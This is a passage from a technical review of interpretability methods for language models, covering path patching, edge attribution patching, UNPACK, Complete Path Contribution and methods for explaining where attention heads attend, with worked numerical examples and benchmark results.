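| | 4 | 15::13 | 145.4 | 13::3 | 0.584 |
| " her" minus " him" | 1 | 17::14 | 159.2 | 17::14 | 2.949 |
| | 2 | 18::11 | 157.0 | 13::11 | 1.885 |
| | 3 | 13::11 | 145.0 | 15::13 | 1.863 |
| | 4 | 15::13 | 112.3 | 22::2 | 0.365 |

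For both observables, heads 17::14, 13::11 and 15::13 are in the top four by vector length and by effect. Two random lists of four heads out of 384 would share three or more about once in 600,000 draws. The exception is 18::11, which has a very long vector but little effect, perhaps because of where it attends.

The vectors' lengths poorly predict the size of their effects. For " she" minus " he", the vector of 15::13 is 62% as long as that of 17::14, but its effect is 24% as large. For " her" minus " him", 13::11 and 15::13 have almost the same effect, although one vector is 29% longer than the other.

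Length is also less useful for longer paths. An early head such as 6::6 influences the output along many paths, so Dunefsky and Cohan don't use the length of its vector along one path to measure its importance. The length also excludes attention weights, and a longer path has several of them. The ranking therefore works best for choosing the last head on a path.

### Path patching

To find the rest of the path, Dunefsky and Cohan use path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). It needs two prompts that lead to different outputs, called clean and dirty, such as one with a male name and one with a female name. Suppose the researcher wants to test the connection from a component $c$ to a later component $c'$. The stream that $c'$ reads is a sum, so the researcher can replace only the part that $c$ wrote:

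$$x' = x'_{\text{clean}} - o_{\text{clean}} + o_{\text{dirty}} ,$$

where $o_{\text{clean}}$ and $o_{\text{dirty}}$ are the outputs of $c$ on the two prompts. The score is the resulting change in the observable.

For a longer path, the researcher repeats this step. They run the second component on its modified input, save the result as its new dirty output, swap that into the third component's input, and continue to the logits. Everything off the path keeps its clean value. The original version of path patching rewrites the model as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the input. Dunefsky and Cohan's version avoids this computationally intensive step.

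In the two-head example from earlier, the patching score can also be calculated from the path's feature vector. Take $(1,3)$ as the clean input, where the path contributes 2.0, and $(3,2)$ as the dirty input, where it contributes 0.4. The patching score is 0.4 − 2.0 = −1.6. The change in the input is $(2,-1)$, and its dot product with the path's feature vector, $(-1,2)$, is −4. Multiplying that by the attention weights, 0.8 and 0.5, also gives −1.6.

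The two results agree because the example keeps the attention weights fixed. In a real model, path patching reruns each head on its modified input, so the head's attention pattern may change. A path can then get a high score because it changes a later head's attention pattern, but the feature vector for that path doesn't include this effect. It makes sense to repeat the patch with the attention patterns frozen and see how much of the effect remains before carrying an observable along the path.

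The score also depends on the prompts. As Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. If the prompt requires choosing between two names and the contrasting version replaces one of them with a random name, the experiment measures how the model picks the right name over a random one, not how it comes up with a name in the first place.

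### The greedy search and how it fails

Testing every path is out of the question, so Dunefsky and Cohan search backward from the logits. They patch each component's direct connection to the logits and keep the $k$ with the largest effects. They extend each of these paths by one earlier component in every possible way, keep the best $k$ extensions of each, and reduce the resulting $k^2$ paths to the best $k$. The search repeats this until the paths are long enough. With $n$ rounds, $m$ components and a cost of $p$ per patch, the total cost is

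$$O\big(nk\,(pm + m \log m)\big).$$

GPT-Neo-1.3B has 408 components, so four rounds with $k = 5$ would take at most about 8,200 patches for each pair of prompts, which is manageable. Dunefsky and Cohan chose the longer paths they study by patching a single pair of prompts, so another pair might have led them to other paths.

The search can discard the strongest paths in the model. In a linear part of the model, a component's score is the sum of the scores of all paths into it, so large positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose component A has two incoming paths, with scores of 5 and −4.8, and component B has one, with a score of 1. A's total is 0.2 and B's is 1, so with $k = 1$ the search follows B and never examines A's inputs. It misses two paths that are each about five times as strong as the one it found. A larger $k$ helps only if it is large enough to include A.

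This kind of cancellation occurs in language models, as with head 0::2 in Janiak and colleagues' four-layer model and the opposing name mover heads of GPT-2 Small. A possible safeguard is to rank components by the sum of their inputs' absolute contributions, which is 9.8 for A and 1 for B. With the attention patterns frozen, this requires no further model runs, because each contribution is a dot product between the component's feature vector and an earlier component's output. However, the search would also follow many components whose inputs cancel on every prompt, from which the researcher would learn little.

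### Edge attribution patching

Dunefsky and Cohan suggest edge attribution patching as a faster substitute for path patching. It extends attribution patching from components to connections, with the score

$$s(c \to c') = (o_{\text{dirty}} - o_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{x'}\, m ,$$

where $m$ is the observable and the gradient is taken at the input of $c'$ on the clean prompt. Like attribution patching, it scores everything at once, here all 81,000 connections, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each.

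The gradient in this formula is itself a feature vector, because it is the observable carried back along every path from $c'$ to the logits, including paths through attention patterns unless the researcher freezes them. A connection's score therefore adds up the contributions of all the paths that continue from it to the logits, and these can cancel, just as contributions from the paths into a component can.

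A common refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as in integrated gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this version for a large-scale comparison of circuits because it scores all the components together. The points can lie between the prompts' input embeddings or between their activations inside the model.

Mueller and colleagues compared ways of finding circuits on a benchmark. Attribution methods and mask optimization, which learns which connections to keep, did best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) used the same benchmark for an open competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. For each method, they built circuits ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model by keeping the highest-ranked connections and replacing the others with their values on a contrasting prompt. They measured each circuit's faithfulness,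 or how closely it reproduced the model's preference for the correct answer. The table gives the average distance from perfect faithfulness over all sizes, so 0 is best. In the indirect-object task, the model must name the person receiving something. The colour task is a simple multiple-choice question about an object, and the science task uses harder school questions.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colour, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama-3.1 8B |
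|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same, averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| The same, averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Connections with stable signs, chosen by optimization | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not submitted |
| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 | 0.57 | not submitted | not submitted |

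Plain edge attribution patching remains competitive. Averaging the gradient helped a lot on Qwen but made the results worse on both Llama tasks shown. The method in the fifth row drops connections that push the output up on one prompt and down on another. This gave excellent circuits in the small models but a poor one for the colour task in Llama.

Exact patching sometimes does worse than its approximation. On a companion measure that rewards circuits for raising the correct answer (higher is better), exact patching scored 2.30 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for edge attribution patching averaged over inputs. On Qwen, exact patching scored 1.21 and the approximation scored 1.63. This is probably because connections interact, so those with the largest individual effects need not form the best circuit.

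Only the method in the last row of the table, Isolating Path Effects by Brunello and colleagues, scores whole paths. It changes what components pass to one another along a path to remove only that path's effect. Arad and colleagues contrast this with patching methods that remove a group of paths sharing certain connections. Isolating Path Effects was among the best methods on GPT-2 Small but not much better than chance on Qwen, so scoring whole paths does not guarantee a good circuit.

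Inaccurate scores can also produce good circuits. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching for individual components on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest effects. It was 15% to 22% on the indirect-object task and at least 42% on factual recall. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 4::11, part of the known indirect-object circuit, by a factor of 4.4. The head therefore ranked 27th instead of 7th, and a backward search that kept the top 20 heads would have dropped it.

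Zhang and Wang also provide a warning sign for such cases, the size of the second-order error relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^T H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|} ,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated effect and $\delta^T H \delta$ is the curvature term from their error formula. They recommend checking components with a value above 0.3, and 4::11 had a value of 1.32. Correcting it raised the head to 12th place. In a test on GPT-2 Small with a lower threshold of 0.1, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, at 28% of the cost.

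A follow-up by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), patches a few components exactly and uses the errors it finds to adjust the remaining estimates. It warns that accurate estimates for individual components don't guarantee a faithful circuit when researchers intervene on all of them together.

*Beyond Patching* removes the need for a contrasting prompt. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, collects weight gradients over paraphrases of the same prompts, finds the directions those gradients share, and ranks heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, it performed about as well as, or better than, edge attribution patching and its variants. However, the ranking doesn't show which components feed into which, so it can only supply candidates for a path.

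The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* recommends treating attribution rankings as proposals and using interventions to confirm the connections that remain. This is sound advice for a backward trace, since a path of three or four components takes only a few patches to check.

### UNPACK

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes UNPACK, a selector that uses one forward pass and no patching, gradients or training. UNPACK first credits each component with its direct contribution to the chosen logit or logit difference, then propagates this credit backward until it reaches the input tokens.

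A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads from, and an MLP's output is a sum over neurons. Both have the form $\sum_i \phi_i U_i$, where $\phi_i$ is an attention weight or a neuron's activation and $U_i$ is the vector it multiplies. If credit $I$ arrives at the component, item $i$ receives

$$I_i = I\,\frac{r_i}{D}, \qquad r_i = \phi_i\,(U_i \cdot d).$$

For components that write directly to the logits, $d$ is the direction of the chosen output. For components further back, it is the direction that the layer itself wrote. The denominator $D$ is normally the sum of all $r_i$.

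UNPACK then divides each item's credit among the earlier components that produced it. For a neuron, each earlier component receives credit in proportion to what it added to the neuron's input. For a head, the credit splits into three branches of one third each:

- The key branch rewards components that raised the attention score by what they wrote at the position the head reads from.
- The query branch rewards components that raised the score by what they wrote at the head's own position.
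- The value branch rewards components that supplied the content the head moved.

The equal weights are a convention and do not follow from the mathematics. The split still lets UNPACK cover more than a feature vector, which covers only the value branch.

The denominator needs protection, because when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, dividing by their sum inflates the credit. UNPACK therefore sets a floor:

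$$D = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\,\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\; 0.8\sum_i |r_i|\Big).$$

In a test with 15 short prompts, Chen and colleagues removed input tokens in order of credit and checked whether the prediction fell faster when they removed the highest-ranked tokens first. Without the floor, the rankings passed on 53% of prompts, which is about chance. They passed on all 15 with any factor from 0.2 to 2.0 in place of 0.8.

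The floor also hides the cancelling paths from the earlier example. Suppose component A is a head that writes directly to the logits, and its contributions of +5 and −4.8 come from two positions. A receives a credit of 0.2. Without the floor, $D$ is 0.2, and the two positions correctly receive credits of 5 and −4.8. With the floor, $D$ is $0.8 \times 9.8 = 7.84$, and they receive only 0.13 and −0.12. The path through component B keeps its full credit of 1, so UNPACK would also rank it above both of A's paths.

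Another limitation is that UNPACK passes back a number instead of a vector. In the value branch, a component gets credit for its share of everything the head moved, even if that share doesn't affect the observable. UNPACK is therefore better suited to proposing a path than to measuring its contribution. The researcher can carry the observable back along the proposed path to find the direction it reads.

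On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK's paths with three connections that earlier researchers had established by path patching. They started traces at the receiving heads on 100 prompts, ranked the earlier heads by credit in the relevant branch, and left out heads in layer 0:

- Heads that suppress the repeated name feed the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. UNPACK found a suppressing head in every trace, with a median rank of 1.
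- Heads that detect a repeated name feed the values of the suppressing heads. One type of detecting head appeared in 95% of traces with a median rank of 1, and another in 96% with a median rank of 2.
- Heads that attend to the previous token feed the keys of induction heads. UNPACK found them in 98% of traces, with a median rank of 3.

Each branch carries different information. In the key branch of the same name-copying heads, the suppressing heads appeared in only 48% of traces and had a median rank of 10. Results were more mixed on the task of predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. For each of four claims about that circuit, at least one of the named components ranked in the top four after the researchers excluded layer 0, but others ranked as low as 31st.

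In a separate test on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues removed a component's output from the input to all later attention heads or all later MLPs, and measured the damage to the model's text prediction. They compared this damage with a score for how strongly the component's output drives those later layers. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the two was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs, with no clear decline in larger models. This is good evidence that the connection strengths are meaningful. It doesn't test the credit rule, because they computed the scores before any credit moved backward and measured damage to general text prediction rather than to one observable.

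Components in layer 0 receive high credit whether or not the task is present. Chen and colleagues showed this with control prompts in which no name repeats. Head 3::0, which detects repeated names, supplied 4.4% of the credit reaching the suppressing heads on the original prompts and 0.2% on the controls. The share from head 0::1, which is in layer 0, rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. The researchers suggest that layer-0 components act like a constant bias. These components contribute to the output, but they don't explain what is special about the task.

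Excluding layer 0 is a crude remedy because heads 0::1 and 0::10 belong to the known indirect-object circuit, and a search that skips the layer misses them. Comparing credit with a matched control is more informative, but it requires a contrasting prompt, which UNPACK was supposed to avoid. Chen and colleagues had no suitable control for the task involving years.

When listing paths, UNPACK also drops any credit below 0.001. If an effect is spread over thousands of weak paths, the list can miss most of it, which becomes more likely as models get deeper.

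### Complete Path Contribution

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score whole paths directly, including those that cancel. As in integrated gradients, they move in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. A path $p$ visits one unit in each layer, with activations $A^0, A^1, \dots, A^L$ from input to output. Its contribution is

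$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{\partial A^0}{\partial \alpha}\; d\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. By the chain rule, the contributions of all the paths add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. Adding up only the paths through one unit gives that unit's contribution, and the same works for a connection or any larger part of the network.

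This method multiplies the derivatives at each point and then averages the products. Applying integrated gradients separately at each layer and multiplying the averages generally gives a different number, because the derivatives along a path tend to change together.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that computes $d = a + b - ab$. An intermediate unit $c$ computes the product $ab$, so $a$ can reach the output directly or through $c$, and so can $b$. With a baseline of zero, the path from $a$ through $c$ contributes

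$$-\int_0^1 (\alpha b)\,a\;d\alpha = -\frac{ab}{2} .$$

The table compares these contributions with two kinds of path patching, using $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ for the numbers.

| Path | Contribution | Effect of patching only this path | Effect of restoring only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to d$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1$ |
| $a \to c \to d$ | $-ab/2 = -1$ | $-ab = -2$ | $0$ |
| $b \to c \to d$ | $-ab/2 = -1$ | $-ab = -2$ | $0$ |
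| $b \to d$ | $b = 2$ | $b = 2$ | $b = 2$ |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Only the contributions add up to the output, which is $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$. Patching one path at a time counts the product twice, because replacing either factor with zero removes the whole product. Restoring one path at a time never counts the product, because the other factor is still zero. The direct path from unit $a$ contributes +1 and its path through $c$ contributes −1, so its net contribution is zero and a ranking of units would place it last.

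Liu and colleagues find the $k$ strongest paths with a best-first search that starts at the input. For each unfinished path, they compute an upper bound on the absolute contribution of any path that continues it. The search always extends the unfinished path with the highest bound. When a finished path reaches the top of the list, its exact contribution is at least as large as every remaining bound, so no remaining path can have a larger contribution.

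The bound uses absolute values, so positive and negative continuations can't cancel in it. Components like A in the earlier example would have a bound of at least 5, so the search would examine them before anything worth 1. On a small image classifier, Liu and colleagues compared this search with layer-by-layer searches like Dunefsky and Cohan's, except that these kept the most important connections or neurons. To find all the strongest paths, the search over connections had to list about 100 times as many paths as the researchers asked for, and the search over neurons had to list about 10,000 times as many.

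Cancellation was common in that classifier. When Liu and colleagues split a neuron's contribution into full paths, the ratio of the positive and negative parts to the net result was about three times as high as when they split it by connection. Less than 0.1% of the paths explained half of the output, compared with about 1% of the connections and nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. The smaller percentage doesn't necessarily make the explanation simpler, because the network has about 1.6 billion paths. 0.1% of them could still be more than a million, while nearly 10% of a layer is about a dozen neurons.

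The tests covered image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, but no language models. Lu and colleagues had already used an equivalent score, called influence paths, on an older kind of language model in 2020 and extended it to BERT in 2021, though without a search guaranteed to find the strongest paths. The new search found the top 100,000 of about $10^{28}$ paths through a 12-layer image classifier in 11 minutes on a laptop, but it needed up to 80 gigabytes of memory. For GPT-2 Small, a single matrix of derivatives between two layers would take 2.5 terabytes. Using whole heads as units would reduce the number of paths but make tight bounds harder to compute.

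The result also depends on the baseline. For a pronoun prompt, a natural baseline would be the same prompt with a name of the other gender. The contributions then account for the difference between the two outputs.

### Which selector to use

Vector length is a good place to start when tracing through a single attention head, because it takes almost no computation and needs no contrasting prompts. The evidence for it comes from two closely related observables in one model, so the researcher should patch the top heads before relying on the ranking.

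Edge attribution patching is the most practical way to search for a longer path in a large model. It has the broadest track record on language models, and its errors matter less if the researcher then checks the best candidates with path patching. In a small model, the researcher can run the greedy search with exact patches from the start. In either case, the inputs of some low-scoring components are also worth checking, because cancellation can hide strong paths there.

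UNPACK is useful when no good contrasting prompt exists, or when the researcher needs to know whether one head affects another through the second head's keys, queries or values. Complete Path Contribution has the strongest mathematical justification because its scores add up and its search is guaranteed to find every strong path. Until someone makes it work on a language model, it is mainly useful for small networks and for measuring how often searches that use less compute miss paths that cancel each other out.

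## Explaining where the heads attend

A backward trace takes its attention weights from a run of the model without explaining them. This leaves out very little on some prompts, but on others the computation that needs explaining is the one that determines which positions the heads attend to.

### What fixed attention weights leave out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attribution graph for this prompt, which holds attention patterns fixed, has a strong direct connection from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out that this isn't a useful explanation, since it only tells us that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

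Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob and ends in either "Aunt" or "Uncle". The observable is the logit of "Sally" minus the logit of "Bob". An induction head has a feature vector whose dot product is 10 with the activation at "Sally" and −10 with the activation at "Bob". If the last word is "Aunt", the head attends to "Sally" with a weight of 0.9 and to "Bob" with a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 8 to the observable. If the last word is "Uncle", the weights swap and the head contributes −8. The feature vector is the same in both cases, and so are the activations at the two names, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The entire difference of 16 therefore comes from the attention weights.

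Something similar may explain head 18::11 of GPT-Neo-1.3B, which had a very long vector for both pronoun observables but little effect. *Observable Propagation* suggests that the head's QK side could be responsible, as it would be if the head attended only weakly to the name. But the head would also have little effect if it attended to the name and the activation there had a small dot product with the vector. Checking the attention weight and the dot product on a few prompts would distinguish these explanations.

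### Whether the OV matrices hold the answer

In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan defend tracing only the OV side because they say QK just moves information around, while the OV matrices do the computation on it. They argue that looking at the OV matrices is how we can find what information the model uses to prefer one token to another.

This is reasonable for the pronoun prompts, which each contain a single name. It fails for the Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob example, where the last word determines the answer but the head's OV matrix acts on the names.

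*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes real heads of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of them attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because features for an "ee" sound at the end of a line match features for a line break after that sound. The head then reads a line break and promotes a line break, as an ordinary induction head does. A trace through its OV matrix would show that the head copies line breaks, but not that it uses rhyme to find them.

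The features a head copies can also differ from those that attract its attention. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) searches for features that matter to both copying and attention, but acknowledges that a feature with a strong effect through the OV matrix may not matter to the attention score.

### Expanding the attention score

Before the softmax, the score a head gives to position $j$ when it reads from position $i$ is

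$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K .$$

(Most models also divide by a constant.) Kamath and colleagues write each of the two activations as a sum of features from a sparse autoencoder. If feature $f$ has activation $a_f$ and direction $v_f$ at the query position, and feature $g$ has activation $b_g$ and direction $v_g$ at the key position, then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, b_g\, \big(v_f^T W_{QK}\, v_g\big) + \text{terms with biases and reconstruction errors}.$$

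They call this expansion QK attribution. Each term belongs to a pair of features, and the terms add up exactly to the score.

As a small example, suppose the query position is the last "Aunt", where the feature "a name comes next" has an activation of 2 and "the current word is Aunt" has an activation of 1. There are three possible key positions. At "Sally", "name" has an activation of 2 and "name of an aunt or uncle" has an activation of 1. At "Mary", a friend mentioned earlier, only "name" is active, also at 2. At "sad", neither feature is active. Suppose also that, in the order of the table's rows, the four values of $v_f^T W_{QK}\, v_g$ are 1, 0, −0.5 and 3.

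| Query feature and key feature | "Sally" | "Mary" | "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name comes next, name | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Name comes next, aunt's or uncle's name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Current word is Aunt, name | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Current word is Aunt, aunt's or uncle's name | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Attention weight after the softmax | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The attention score can also be traced backward. With the query held fixed, $s_{ij} = (W_{QK}^T x_i)\cdot x_j$, so $W_{QK}^T x_i$ is a direction in the residual stream at position $j$. A researcher can carry this direction back through the OV matrices of earlier heads, as with an observable, to find where the content that matches the query came from.

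Luger and colleagues traced a case where this mattered, in a text about a trip to Zambia. A head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The largest term in the score paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature, which an earlier head had written at "a" after reading "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. So Dunefsky and Cohan are partly right, since the deciding content passed through an OV matrix, but that matrix belonged to the earlier head, and the path ended in a key instead of the logits.

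### Which heads carry a connection

A score is only worth explaining if the head matters for the output. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading, which is the amount each head contributes to a connection between two features. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, at positions $p_s$ and $p_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^T W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{p_t p_s} .$$

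The term in brackets is the target's direction carried back through the head and multiplied by the source's direction.

The features have to be in adjacent layers because the number of routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection crosses one layer of heads. However, connections through MLPs are linear with transcoders but not with this method, and they may apply only to the prompt under study.

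### Induction, antonyms and multiple choice

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the last position. Their attention scores combined a general match for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features only from these heads' keys at the "Sally" token. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

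The experiment required changing roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it and compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. Traces that hold attention fixed can't predict this kind of compensation.

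The information about an aunt at the "Sally" token was traced to heads that attend from first names to the titles before them, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Here, these heads write that the previous token was "Aunt", and induction relies on this earlier step.

In the antonym example, the model completes the French for 'The opposite of "small" is "' with "grand". A limited group of heads turned features for "small" into features for "large". Their attention depended on "opposite" features in the query and, to a lesser degree, on "adjective" features in the key. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible". The OV matrices matter here because they reverse the meaning, but the query determines whether the model uses that reversal.

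In the multiple-choice study, the model had to pick the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The heads that carried the letter "B" to the output generally tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and adding them to those of A or C, and report that the results support the mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

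Another of their studies suggests that QK does more than move information. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers trace back to similar features on "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour matches, and the other when it doesn't. Changing one "yellow" feature and one "red" feature in these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The comparison seems to take place in the attention scores, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the model works out the banana's colour first.

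These are studies of individual prompts, and a pattern found on one may not hold in general. Luger and colleagues examined a head that attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1", which is a separate token. Attributions on single examples were consistent with the head doing this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried all these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

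### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains attention scores, but the head's output depends on the weights after the softmax, and each position's weight depends on the scores at all positions. In the table above, the largest term for "Sally" is 4, from the match between two name features. It explains why the head attends more to "Sally" than to "sad", but not why it attends more to "Sally" than to "Mary", which has the same term. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms at every position, including the negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find which terms kept the head from attending elsewhere.

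Comparing two positions at a time helps, because the softmax's denominator cancels:

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik} .$$

The same cancellation makes a logit difference a good observable. For "Sally" and "Mary", the difference is $6 - 3 = 3$, which comes entirely from the last row of terms.

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) uses this difference to compare the first token with its strongest competitor. The first token is often an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. After a small change to the hidden state in a Qwen2.5 model, the score difference and the attention to the first token moved in the same direction in 97.7% of cases, but the correlation between the sizes of the two changes was only 0.54. The score difference therefore predicts the direction of a change in attention well but predicts its size poorly, since the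 size also depends on the other positions and on how close the weight already is to 0 or 1.

### Attention-causal communication

Training autoencoders is a lot of work just to explain one head's attention. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) instead use the model's weights and a single forward pass. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there without what those components wrote to that subspace.

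They get the candidate subspaces from the singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$, which splits the score into separate channels:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Each channel $k$ pairs a direction $u_k$ in the query token with a direction $v_k$ in the key token, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pairing. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 channels.

In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella account for the softmax by replacing it with a linear measure called relative attention, which is the score at the chosen position minus the average score at the others. In the table, "Sally" has a relative attention of $6 - (3 + 0)/2 = 4.5$. The match on names contributes only 2, because "Mary" has it too, while the match on aunts contributes 3. They first pick the fewest channels that account for the total, and then the fewest components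 writing to those channels. They repeat the procedure for each component that is itself a head, which produces a circuit for the prompt.

The subspaces were consistently small, and altering what the components wrote in them changed the model's performance. The method also found signals that direct heads towards attention sinks.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) revises the method as ACC++. It treats each combination of a component and a channel as a separate candidate, whereas the original method chose components and channels independently. It also replaces relative attention, which counts every competing position equally, with the actual softmax, in which most of the competition comes from the highest-scoring positions. ACC++ ranks the candidates by integrated gradients of the attention weight, then removes them in that order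 until the weight falls below a threshold.

In the table, removing the match on aunts lowers the attention to "Sally" from 0.95 to 0.49, while removing the larger match on names lowers it only to 0.84. The threshold is 1.5 to 2.5 times an equal share of the attention. With 20 positions, an equal share is 0.05, so a factor of 2.5 gives a threshold of 0.125. The researchers chose this range by looking at the distribution of attention weights. A lower threshold gives larger circuits.

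The revised circuits are much smaller. For indirect-object prompts in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components to 87 and from 7,086 connections to 215. For pronoun prompts in GPT-2 Small, it shrank from 114 components to 27 and from 263 connections to 28. The paper reports a 50% to 90% reduction in components, but its averages range from 38% to 93%. The smaller circuits agreed with circuits from earlier research about as well as the larger ones did, so most of what ACC++ removed was probably noise.

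The researchers had a language model describe each signal. They counted a signal as interpretable if a judge model matched its description to strongly activating text more often than to random text. By this lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Since Gemma is the largest of the three, signals may be harder to interpret in larger models.

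Head 9::9 of GPT-2 Small copies the recipient's name to the output, whether that name comes first or second in the opening clause. With "Jack and Kelly", where Kelly is the recipient, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and 9::9 uses this mark to attend to her name. When the recipient comes first, 9::9 relies on more generic cues about parallel structure. The combined signals reaching its query in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity. The head's OV matrix and its feature vector are the same in both cases, so a backward trace with fixed attention would present two different mechanisms as one.

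ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. It is also less direct for the many models that rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. Franco and colleagues move these rotations into the token vectors so that each head keeps one set of channels, but how a component's output affects the score still depends on the distance between tokens.

### Contrastive covariance

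If a researcher already suspects which property a head matches on, there is a more targeted method. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect the head's queries $q$ and keys $k$ from many prompts and sort the pairs by whether they match on that property. They then subtract one average from the other:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{no match}\,].$$

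If the two groups are otherwise equal, $\Delta C$ contains only the part of the query-key interaction due to the match. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that encode the property in the queries and in the keys. In small attention heads trained on artificial data, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. When the head had too few, the properties overlapped and the method could not separate them.

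Lee and colleagues applied the method to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that find items of a given category in a list, such as fruits. Each category took up a single dimension. Swapping two tokens' components in the space of five categories moved some, but not all, of the attention from one token to the other. These heads therefore also use information outside that space.

In another task, the prompt describes objects in boxes, and the model has to identify which box holds the jam. The heads used both the jam's position in the list, represented in two or three dimensions, and the object's identity, represented in nine or ten. Swapping both components moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect.

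The same directions split each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. The remainder shows when the chosen properties are not enough to explain the score. The method needs no autoencoder, but it can only find properties that the researcher thought to contrast.

### When fixed attention is enough

A trace with fixed attention is enough when the heads on the path attend to the same positions in the prompts being compared, and the difference lies in what they read there. To check this, take two contrasting prompts with matching positions and record each head's attention weights and dot products, $c_j = y \cdot x_j$. The change in the head's contribution splits exactly into two sums:

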